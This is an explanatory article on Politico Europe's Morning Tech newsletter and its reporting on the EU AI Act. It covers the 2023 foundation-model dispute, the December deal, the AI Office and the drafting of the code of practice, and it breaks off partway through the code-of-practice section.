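# Politico Europe's Morning Tech newsletter and the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2025

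## What Morning Tech is, who writes it and who reads it

Morning Tech is a daily newsletter on European technology policy. Politico Europe, a news organisation based in Brussels, sells it to organisations through its subscription service, Politico Pro. Politico Europe's technology desk reports on chips, cloud computing, online platforms, data protection and artificial intelligence.

Morning Tech is of interest to people who follow AI governance because it covers the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Governments and lawmakers settled much of the text in private. Morning Tech's reporters obtained drafts and letters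 during the talks, so the newsletter comes close to a contemporary record of them, although it is awkward to use as a source because most people cannot read it.

Politico Europe started in April 2015 as a joint venture between the American news organisation Politico and Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Bild* and *Welt*. In August 2021 Axel Springer agreed to buy all of Politico for about $1 billion, and it now owns both the American and the European operation. The Pro service started later in 2015. The company describes Pro, on the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership* page, as supplying organisations with daily newsletters, breaking news alerts and analysis so that they can follow policy "in real-time". In 2018 prices started at about €7,000 a year and could reach the high five figures, and Pro had some 45,000 subscribers across all its subjects. These figures are old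 and are not broken down for Morning Tech.

Politico also publishes technology coverage outside Morning Tech. Anyone can read the articles on its main website. Pro articles are behind a paywall but can later be made free. In April 2025 Pieter Haeck, a senior technology reporter there, told followers on the social network Bluesky that one story was "now free to read" for people without a Pro subscription. Politico's other newsletters include Brussels Playbook, the general morning briefing on EU politics, and *Digital Bridge*, which was a weekly on transatlantic technology policy. WeAreDevelopers' *Jasper Bennink*, a speaker profile, mentions another Politico newsletter on technology and AI. The American Politico has also had its own Morning Tech, about Washington, which Cristiano Lima used to write, according to Politico's staff page *Cristiano Lima*. So when a law firm or a campaign group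 credits "Politico", that alone doesn't show that the item ran in the Brussels Morning Tech.

### How an EU law is made, and why drafts leak

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose most EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then work on each proposal separately. In the Parliament, lead members called rapporteurs draft amendments and negotiate with the other political groups before the Parliament adopts a position. In the Council, officials from the 27 member states go through the text article by article, chaired by the country that holds the six-month rotating presidency. The presidency circulates compromise drafts until enough governments agree on a common position.

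The Parliament's and the Council's positions seldom match, so both institutions and the Commission send small teams into a closed negotiation called a trilogue. Their working document typically has four columns, for the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and the compromise wording as it develops. A trilogue can take many sessions over many months. Once the teams have a provisional deal, lawyers and translators clean up the text, and the Parliament and the Council each hold a formal vote. Amendments are rare by then, so members who dislike a clause usually have to accept or reject the whole package.

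For weeks, only the participants in the talks have the documents that contain the decisive wording. Subscribers pay to learn about it while they can still influence it. A company that learns on a Tuesday that a draft would require it to test its models can write to a ministry before the next session, but if it waits for the published text, it is too late. People inside the talks have their own reasons to leak. A negotiator who is losing an argument may want the other side's draft in the press, and will want to stay anonymous. A leaked draft is good evidence of the wording on a certain day but poor evidence of the final wording, while an unnamed official's account is evidence of what one participant wanted people to think.

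Private conversation is normal in Brussels, and not only about AI. The Council of the EU (2026) surveyed the city's accredited correspondents in February 2026 for the study *Live from Brussels II*. About four in five rated the institutions' off-the-record briefings as highly important to their work, and about 97% used messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal as a source of information.

### The reporters and their sources

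Gian Volpicelli was the Politico reporter most closely tied to the AI Act in 2023, the year of the main negotiation. Politico hired Volpicelli from *Wired* in August 2022 (Roush, *Volpicelli hired by Politico to cover tech in Europe*, 2022), and Volpicelli left two years later (Roush, *Bloomberg hires Volpicelli to cover Europe tech*, 2024). Volpicelli was therefore at Politico during the November 2023 dispute over foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called.

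Haeck was at Politico before Volpicelli arrived and stayed on afterwards. Haeck joined in May 2021 from the Belgian business daily *De Tijd*, according to The Org's career profile *Pieter Haeck*, and Journa's article index, also titled *Pieter Haeck*, lists Politico bylines up to May 2026. Mathieu Pollet (2025) was a Politico technology reporter in October 2025, when he posted about Europe's dependence on American suppliers. Eliza Gkritsi covered technology for Euractiv in mid-2024 and had moved to Politico by 3 November 2025, the date of Gkritsi's *The EU can’t figure out what to do about ChatGPT* (2025).

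It is harder to establish who signed Morning Tech itself, because no signed issue has turned up in open sources. The Org's profile describes Haeck as "leading" the newsletter but gives no start date. At least one of Haeck's own posts, from spring 2025, connects the reporter to it directly, with the words "Exclusive, in Morning Tech" and a link to the Pro site. Nothing comparable ties Volpicelli, Pollet or Gkritsi to particular editions. They may well have written for it, since reporters on a small desk usually do, but that is a guess from how newsrooms work.

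The exclusive concerned 62 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had asked the Commission about Hungary's possible use of facial recognition to identify people at Pride events. In another post, Haeck called the Hungarian plan the first real test of the EU's AI rules. Haeck's other posts from April and May 2025 give a fair idea of the material Haeck works from. They cover a leaked draft of a strategy for start-ups, the Commission's plan to simplify record-keeping under the EU's data protection law, and a top Commission official, unnamed in the post, who was open to a "targeted" amendment of the AI Act. They also include on-the-record interviews, for instance with the technology billionaire John Collison, and remarks politicians made on stage at Politico's own AI & Tech Summit.

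Letters are an important source of news on this beat. The US government wrote to the Commission to object to the code of practice, the voluntary document that model providers can use to show they meet the Act's duties. Bloomberg reported the letter first, as Haeck's post acknowledged, and Politico then obtained the full text and offered it to subscribers. A month earlier, current and former lawmakers had sent the Commission a letter about the same code. The *Financial Times* broke that story, and Fortune (2025) printed the letter in full, which let readers check the reporting against it. MEPs had also written a letter in July 2024 about who should help draft the code, which ANSA covered in *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). Such letters are meant for the press as well as the addressee, and a reporter who receives one early usually gets it from someone who wants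 it read.

### Rivals, and what can be traced

Politico was one of several outlets covering EU policy. Euractiv, a news site founded in 1999 and bought by the Belgian group Mediahuis in May 2023, has run a technology newsletter since 2019 and makes much of its reporting free to read. Its technology editor, Luca Bertuzzi, later became senior AI correspondent at MLex, according to the MLex page *Luca Bertuzzi*. MLex is a regulatory news service that sells daily newsletters, including one on AI, to companies and their advisers. Agence Europe publishes a daily bulletin on the EU institutions. In 2026, when the Council was working on a revision of the Act, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described a presidency draft that the agency "was able to consult", its usual wording for a leaked document. The French outlet Contexte and the German outlet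 Table.Media sell similar specialist policy briefings.

Few reporters cover EU tech policy, and several have moved between outlets. Volpicelli went from Politico to Bloomberg, Bertuzzi from Euractiv to MLex, and Gkritsi from Euractiv to Politico. Reporters who move take their contacts with them, so two outlets reporting the same thing may be relying on the same few officials, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

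Outsiders find most of Politico's reporting on the AI Act in other people's writing. The EU AI Act Newsletter, a free digest on Substack, regularly summarises it. One 2026 edition relays a story by Haeck, based on a draft agenda, that a parliamentary committee had invited the AI company Anthropic to a hearing about its Mythos model. The digest credits only "POLITICO". Campaigners cite Politico's open website. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites, in a footnote, a Politico article on the Commission's openness to "targeted changes". Neither source points to Morning Tech. Items that appeared only in the newsletter and that nobody quoted have left no public trace. The quoted items are presumably the more dramatic ones, so the surviving record probably makes the newsletter look more focused on scoops than it was.

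### Who reads it

The best-known evidence of Politico's influence is a poll of EU decision-makers that the research company Savanta ran for BCW, a public relations firm that now trades as Burson. BCW announced in 2022 that 80% of respondents said Politico influenced their decisions, which put it first. Reuters followed at 77%, according to MediaPost's *Politico Seen As Top New Source By EU Decision-Makers*. Two news sites that specialise in the EU, Euractiv and EUobserver, scored 53% and 48%.

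A year later Politico was at 74%, level with *The Economist* and one point ahead of the *Financial Times*, according to Burson's *EU Media Poll 2023* (2023). Savanta interviewed 170 people online between April and July 2023: 20 MEPs, 60 staff of the institutions and 90 "Brussels opinion formers". Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be around seven points either way, so the order of the top three and Politico's drop from 80% could both be sampling noise. The make-up of the sample matters more, because over half the respondents were opinion formers, 80% of whom rated Politico influential, while institution staff put *The Economist* first. Respondents credited Politico above all with insider access. The share who got their news from email newsletters fell from 79% to 56% in one year. That drop is too large to be sampling noise, but a change in the question or in the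 mix of respondents could explain it.

Burson presented another edition of its poll on 28 May 2025, as its *EU Media Poll 2025 Launch* (2025) had announced. Within days Euractiv, which had come fifth, questioned the poll's integrity because of its small sample. Euractiv is a competitor with an interest in the matter, but its criticism has some merit.

In a separate survey, the Council of the EU contacted 917 accredited journalists, and 143 (15.6%) answered. When asked which news organisations set the agenda in Brussels, 88% put Politico among their top three, against 74% for the *Financial Times* and 26% each for Euractiv and Reuters. The result shows whom reporters follow, and the respondents also said they used the same outlets most when researching their own stories. Politico therefore has a second route to influence, through other journalists' reporting. More than two-thirds of accredited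 journalists are political generalists, and a generalist writing about AI law for a national paper will probably start from what a specialist has already published.

These surveys asked about Politico as a whole, not Morning Tech, and most respondents will know the name from Playbook and the open website. A paid newsletter with a few thousand readers could still matter a lot on one file if the right few hundred people read it. MLex scored only 15% in Burson's 2023 poll, which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

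### Money and conflicts of interest

Politico Europe earns money from subscriptions, advertising and sponsored events, and subscriptions brought in nearly half of its revenue in 2018. Each source of income raises questions about its independence when it covers regulation. Sponsors also buy space in its newsletters. A March 2018 edition of Brussels Playbook, for example, was "presented by EPP Group", the largest political group in the European Parliament, which Playbook covers. Open sources do not show whether technology companies sponsored Morning Tech during the AI Act talks.

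Subscribers are the subtler problem, because the people with most reason to pay thousands of euros for early news of a draft are those who want to change it. They include regulated companies and the consultancies that lobby for them. Even without slanting a story, a publisher helps well-funded lobbies more than a small charity by choosing which drafts to chase and selling the news first to those who can afford it. But the desk also reported on lobbying, and not only for subscribers. In April 2025 Haeck promoted a free analysis of how Brussels had stopped defending its technology rules, which described the new line as "pushed by Big Tech lobby groups and industry frontrunners".

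The third issue is the owner's contract with OpenAI. Axel Springer and OpenAI announced a partnership on 13 December 2023, days after negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act. According to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), ChatGPT would give users summaries of selected articles from Politico and other Springer titles, including paywalled ones, with attribution and links. OpenAI could also train its models on Springer content. The companies did not disclose the price, as Axios noted in *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks content licensing deal with Axel Springer* (2023) cites the *Wall Street Journal* as saying the partnership is multiyear, and adds that it is reportedly non-exclusive. The Decoder (2023) put the value at tens of millions of euros a year and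 worried that the payment "could silence Springer".

From that date Politico's parent, Axel Springer, was taking money from OpenAI, whose models the Act regulates. But Axel Springer also owns a large archive and had blocked OpenAI's crawlers before the deal, so as a rights holder it gains from strict copyright duties on AI developers, while OpenAI would prefer light ones. Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive, presented the partnership as a way to bring quality and a business model to journalism in the age of AI. Politico describes its mission as "focused, nonpartisan journalism", in text that the German Marshall Fund reproduces. No fuller reply from Politico on OpenAI, sponsors or lobbying subscribers has surfaced, and there is no evidence that the contract changed a story. Checking would mean comparing the newsletter's treatment of OpenAI before and after December 2023, which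 requires a subscription and the back issues.

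## Foundation models and the December deal, 2023

In early March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Politico ran an article on what the chatbot meant for the AI Act, *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*. In it, Volpicelli (2023) wrote that ChatGPT was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board". Indexes of press coverage credit the article to Politico and date it to 3 or 7 March, but nothing links it to an edition of Morning Tech.

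Judging by a summary in The European Conservative, a political magazine, much of the article concerned a dispute inside the European Parliament. In February the two MEPs leading on the Act, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed that the high-risk list include AI that generates text without human oversight. Centre-right members objected that this would label dozens of harmless activities as risky. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thought the proposal was too narrow because other general-purpose systems also carried risks.

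### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face hardly any. The duties depended on the "intended purpose" that the provider gave in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, as MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023) explained. A large language model has no single intended purpose, because one company trains it and thousands of others may build it into anything from a homework helper to a recruitment tool.

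Under the proposal, the firm selling the recruitment tool would have carried the high-risk duties, even if it knew little about the model's training data or weaknesses. The company that trained the model would have had almost no duties. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), the proposal only asked suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate", because the Commission had mostly narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers.

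The problem was real but older than ChatGPT. MLex made this point within two weeks, quoting Politico's "broke the EU plan" and replying that governments had been debating general-purpose systems before the chatbot came out. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT went online. That position would have let the Commission write binding rules for such systems later, which Tudorache called kicking "the can down the road". Kutterer points to another weakness in the Council's text, which would have let a provider escape the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. Not everyone in Brussels was starting over, either. On 2 March Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, told MEPs that the Commission would not make new rules for ChatGPT, "because it's a specific application".

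A fuller reply came three years later, when Uuk (2026) called the familiar story "incomplete" in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk attributes the story to "critics of the EU" and names neither Politico nor Volpicelli, so Uuk is replying to a common view rather than to one article. AFP had told the same story about two weeks after Politico, in *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023), and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) wrote in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT and similar systems had surprised EU legislators.

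Uuk bases this case on dates. The Future of Life Institute and others warned in August 2021 that the proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested that such systems might need separate treatment, and the French presidency drafted rules for them in 2022. ChatGPT then made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". Kutterer reads the Slovenian move as explicitly excluding general-purpose AI from the law, but on either reading governments had identified the category a year before ChatGPT. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape the provisions, and so has a stake in showing that the law adapted well, but the dates are sound. Volpicelli's headline describes what happened in Parliament in early 2023 better than it describes the law as a whole.

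### Three positions on foundation models

Parliament gave up on treating all text generators as high-risk. Its position, which the full chamber adopted on 14 June 2023, put separate duties on providers of foundation models in a new Article 28b. Providers would have to identify a model's foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democratic institutions and the rule of law. They would have to reduce those risks with help from independent experts and document any they could not remove. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-made, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Providers would have to show the authorities that they had met these legal obligations. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against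 corporate lobbying, reports that a Stanford University study found most providers fell short of them at the time.

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to find a text that governments and Parliament could both accept. It proposed legally binding duties for all foundation models, with additional duties for a top tier of "high-impact" models. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), providers of high-impact models would have to try to break their own safeguards before release, a practice known as red-teaming, and outside auditors would check the models after release. In one October version, the top tier covered models whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into this tier.

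France, Germany and Italy rejected both approaches in a joint paper circulated on Saturday 18 November. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, and a European body would draw up guidelines. The EU could introduce sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes and a "proper" analysis of what had gone wrong, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported.

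The three governments argued on principle that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", a phrase quoted in ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. They also had an industrial motive, as France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up founded that spring, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser and co-founder of Mistral, had written that Parliament's rules would effectively prohibit European language models.

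Critics answered that a rule without sanctions is hardly mandatory. They also made the more practical objection that if a model's developer has no duty to check it for bias and security flaws, the work and the liability pass to the many smaller firms and public agencies that build on it. Those firms usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The 2021 proposal had the same gap, and the three-country paper would have left much of it open. The paper's case was stronger on timing, because there were not yet any tested methods for measuring the risks that the law would require companies to control.

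### From breakdown to deal

At the trilogue of 24 October, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on the Spanish tiers. The talks broke down on 10 November after larger member states tried to withdraw the tiered approach, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) puts the setback a day earlier, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, and adds that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Parliament has no seat in Council working groups, so this account probably combines two meetings. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* contains the same passage almost word for word, so it isn't separate confirmation.

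Euractiv reported on 10 November that the whole law was in danger, with France leading the opposition and Germany and Italy in support. Georgetown University's CSET relied on Euractiv when it described the deadlock in its newsletter the following week (CSET, 2023). Several newsrooms then obtained the joint paper at about the same time. Euractiv had it, and so did Reuters, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. TIME (*E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*) and Table.Media (*AI Act*, 2023) also had it. No evidence was found that Politico, in Morning Tech or elsewhere, reported the breakdown or the paper before these outlets.

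The most quoted line of the dispute is sometimes credited to Politico. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reports that a member of the European Parliament told Politico the three-country move was "a declaration of war", and attributes to Politico itself the suggestion that this "power grab" could end the Act. But Euractiv printed the same "declaration of war" sentence on 19 November and attributed it to an anonymous "parliament official" who had spoken to Euractiv. One source may have used the line with two reporters, or GZERO Media may have mixed up the outlets. Until someone checks Politico's original article, the quotation is reliable evidence of the mood in Parliament but not of a Politico scoop.

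The anger crossed party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had opposed the high-risk label in the spring, wrote in a post that Parliament could not accept the three countries' proposal, and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity. *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) quotes the post and describes a Commission compromise that dropped the term "foundation model" and required makers of powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring.

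Negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress. Parliament's team was willing to include a code of conduct if it came with binding duties to provide technical information to companies further down the chain and, for models with systemic risk, to meet testing, cybersecurity and environmental standards. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. By then, the governments it represented had abandoned Spain's own proposal. Ambassadors were to discuss a new mandate for the presidency on 1 December.

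The final trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December. The first session lasted 22 hours, and by its end on Thursday the negotiators had provisionally settled the rules for foundation models. The result was close to the Commission's compromise. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that codes would complement the binding rules, not replace them. The talks continued until late on Friday 8 December, mostly over police powers. The Council had changed its position considerably in ten days. A likely reason is that Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and a law that missed December might have had to wait for a new Parliament and Commission.

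The deal was still provisional. Luca Bertuzzi, then Euractiv's technology editor, said in an interview the next day that some articles did not yet have an agreed text and that France and Germany might still speak out against the deal (Hendrix, 2023, *Europe Advances Its AI Act*). The French outlet Contexte had leaked the presidency's draft of 7 December on general-purpose models, and Kutterer's legal analysis a month later still relied on that leak.

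### What the deal required

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and stress-test those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The final Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

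Negotiators used the amount of computation in training to decide which models belong in the upper tier. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Proposals for this threshold during the talks ranged from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold difference.

Kutterer's rough method for estimating the figure is to multiply the number of operations the computers perform per second by the number of seconds they run. If a developer uses 10,000 chips that each sustain 3 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform 3 × 10^18 per second. Over a hundred days, or about 8.6 million seconds, the total is about 2.6 × 10^25, which puts the model above the threshold. With only 1,000 such chips, the total over the same period is about 2.6 × 10^24, roughly a quarter of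 the threshold, and the model has only the basic duties.

Kutterer assumes that OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released two days after the deal, was probably below it. Mixtral was much smaller than the leading models but matched or beat GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model, on many benchmarks, according to Verfassungsblog's *What’s Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). Both placements are inferred from what outsiders knew about the models, not from the developers' compute figures.

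Mixtral also illustrates the main objection to the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that matter over time. The law partly addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it based on other criteria, such as benchmark results or the number of users. A provider above the threshold can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Kutterer's deeper complaint is that the definitions are circular. The law defines systemic risks as those specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. Yet most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. A compute threshold is at least easy to apply, which probably explains why negotiators kept it in such a rushed negotiation.

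### Lobbying behind the governments' positions

The dispute between three capitals and Parliament explains the timetable of November 2023 fairly well, but it explains less about where the capitals' position came from. In an investigation published before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had registered in 2023 up to mid-October. Two-thirds of them, 185, were with companies and trade associations. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when Benifei and Tudorache were pushing for stricter rules. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics.

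Meeting counts show access, not influence, but the group also obtained documents from the Swedish government. Microsoft had asked member states to delete references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models. Meta had sent them a 134-page table laid out like the trilogue's working document, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column where the compromise text would go. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the tiered approach, Microsoft urged negotiators to focus on only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof of inside knowledge. It may be, but Google had called for rules on "only the most capable foundation models" in early September, so the idea was already circulating.

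The group's conclusion that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements off foundation models was premature, because the deal about three weeks later imposed them. The conclusion is better supported on independent checks, since the October version of the top tier included regular vetting by outside auditors, while the duties Kutterer lists from the December text leave evaluation to the provider.

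Bertuzzi thought national governments were the more important lobbyists. In Bertuzzi's view, large American companies had such a poor reputation in Brussels that their opposition tended to unite politicians against them, whereas Mistral had a co-founder with direct access to President Emmanuel Macron and could shape the French position from within. If so, the conflict between national governments and Parliament was partly the result of lobbying, and a reporter who covered only the institutions would have missed much of the cause.

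Politico also reported on lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory credits it with revealing that the US government had sent European policymakers "suggested edits" in August 2023, including one that experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent. That edit closely matched what Microsoft wanted. The story is the most substantial reporting from the 2023 talks that others trace to Politico, though they do not say whether it ran in Morning Tech. After the deal, *France's Mistral takes a victory lap* (Robertson, 2023) returned to Mistral's role, but it ran in Digital Future Daily, a different Politico newsletter.

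### The dispute over police use of AI

Police use of AI prolonged the December negotiations, although foundation models had dominated the headlines in November. Parliament wanted to ban remote biometric identification, which includes identifying people in a crowd by their faces, while governments wanted to keep it available to the police. After the first 22 hours of talks, negotiators had provisionally agreed on the rules for foundation models, and Eunews (2023) reported that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept the Council's position on policing almost in full.

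Parliament got part of what it wanted. The deal banned systems that sort people by race, political opinion or religion, and systems that use personal traits to predict that an individual will commit a crime. Police could still use live facial recognition for narrow purposes, such as preventing an attack, finding a kidnapping victim or locating a suspect in a very serious crime. The ban on emotion recognition covered workplaces and schools but not the police or border guards, and governments won a broad exemption for national security.

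After the deal was announced, Politico reported that the full legal text of 22 December had changed the rules on police facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, protested that the changes were not part of the agreement. The French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net similarly complained in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that negotiators had "gutted" a limit on searching recorded footage for faces during talks that were supposed to be technical, even though Spain's representatives had promised that nothing of substance would change after 8 December. Biometric Update credits only "Politico", so it is unclear whether the story appeared in Morning Tech. The same is true of the other 2023 Politico reporting that other sources cite.

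## Adoption, the AI Office and the code of practice, 2024 to mid-2025

The public could first read the full text of the December deal in January 2024, when Luca Bertuzzi, then still at Politico's competitor Euractiv, put an 892-page working document online. Bertuzzi called this "rather unprecedented" and justified it by the public attention to the law. Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the European Parliament, then shared a 258-page consolidated version, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*. Both documents could be read without a Politico Pro subscription.

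National governments approved the text unanimously on 2 February. France, Germany, Austria and Italy had all had reservations, but three days before the vote the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, had stopped opposing the law. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* gives part of the reason, citing a spokesman who told Politico that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act does not cover AI in medical devices. PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* also relies on Politico for its account of the vote. Both articles credit only "Politico", so neither item can be traced to Morning Tech.

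The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council approved it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August. The duties for general-purpose models would apply from 2 August 2025.

### The AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the Act had passed. The Office is part of the Commission's technology department, not an independent agency. It supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and require them to correct problems. It also promotes the industry, and the Commission lists units for robotics, innovation and AI in health alongside those for regulation and AI safety.

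In a written question in April 2024, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, three MEPs (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024) asked the Commission how it would choose the AI Office's director and whether candidates would appear before Parliament. They wanted an international expert who could withstand "unprecedented lobbying efforts". According to Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development*, the Office was still understaffed and had no leader the following month, though the Commission had identified 64 tasks for it.

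On 23 May the Euronews reporter Kroet (2024), in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*, named Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and the MEP Dragoș Tudorache as possible candidates to head the AI Office. Officials had told Euronews that a decision might have to wait until after the summer, but six days later the Commission appointed Sioli, who had worked for the EU since 1997, as Kroet (2024) reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*.

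In June, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024), Contexte reported that Tudorache would head the AI Safety unit, which tests the most capable models. Four days later, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission had not yet filled the post. It was still vacant in autumn 2025, so either Contexte's sources were wrong or the plans changed.

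The other vacancy was for a lead scientific adviser, who would help the Office judge whether models comply with the law. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked only among its own staff. Bertuzzi (2024), by then writing for MLex, reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* that it found nobody suitable and opened the search to outsiders in October 2024. Dozens of people applied. The post was still empty in May 2025, less than three months before the rules for general-purpose models took effect, according to Kroet (2025) in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*.

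Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, gives several reasons for the delays: advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies pay, recruitment took months, and only EU citizens could apply. The Office had more than 125 staff, while Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, had about 250. Axel Voss had argued in Euractiv that the Office's compliance and safety units alone should have over 200 people by the end of 2025. The comparison with Britain is a little unfair because the two totals cover different kinds of work, but the vacant posts of safety chief and scientific adviser were plainly a weakness. An office short of technical experts has to rely more on outside academics and on the companies it supervises.

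No trace has turned up of Politico or Morning Tech breaking news about these appointments.

### The MEPs' letter in Morning Tech

The AI Office's first large task was the code of practice. In mid-2024 Morning Tech published a letter in which seven MEPs urged the Office to include civil society in the drafting. The seven were Brando Benifei, Svenja Hahn, Kateřina Konečná, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and Kosma Złotowski. They belonged to six political groups, from The Left to the European Conservatives and Reformists, and several had negotiated the Act.

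The MEPs had learned that the Commission planned to begin with the model providers alone. They feared the providers would then "define concrete practices on their own terms", a phrase ANSA quoted. They asked for a process that also included academics, other companies and civil society.

People without a Politico Pro subscription could learn about the letter from issue 56 of the Future of Life Institute's free EU AI Act Newsletter, published on 8 July. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter* reproduces the issue's opening. The issue led with the letter, credited "POLITICO's Morning Tech" and warned that the text was "unfortunately behind a paywall". It named all seven signatories and summarised their argument, so readers knew whom to contact but could not check the summary against the letter. Three days later ANSA published longer quotations, which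 match the summary. ANSA did not name Politico and may have got the letter from an MEP's office.

On 30 July the Commission opened a consultation to businesses, civil society, rights holders and academics as well as providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A separate call, open until 25 August, invited the same kinds of organisation to help draft the code. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary, held online on 30 September.

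The letter may have persuaded the Commission, but there are other possible explanations. Article 56 of the Act already allowed civil society, academics and other experts to support the drafting (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). By the MEPs' own account, the Commission planned to work with providers alone only "initially", so it may always have intended to invite others later. It was also under other pressure, as Euractiv reported in July that MEPs were considering a group to monitor how the Commission applied the law.

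The effect of publication is even harder to isolate. The MEPs had written to the AI Office, so it would have had the letter even if Morning Tech hadn't published it. Publication may have added some embarrassment, and it certainly spread the complaint to people who could then repeat it. Showing that the Commission changed its mind would require its plans from before and after the letter, or an official willing to say so, and neither has come to light. The letter may have sped up or widened the consultation, but there is no evidence that Morning Tech caused it.

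### How the chairs drafted the code

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. A week before the plenary, three MEPs questioned how the Commission was choosing the chairs (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU lawmakers question commission’s selection of chairs*).

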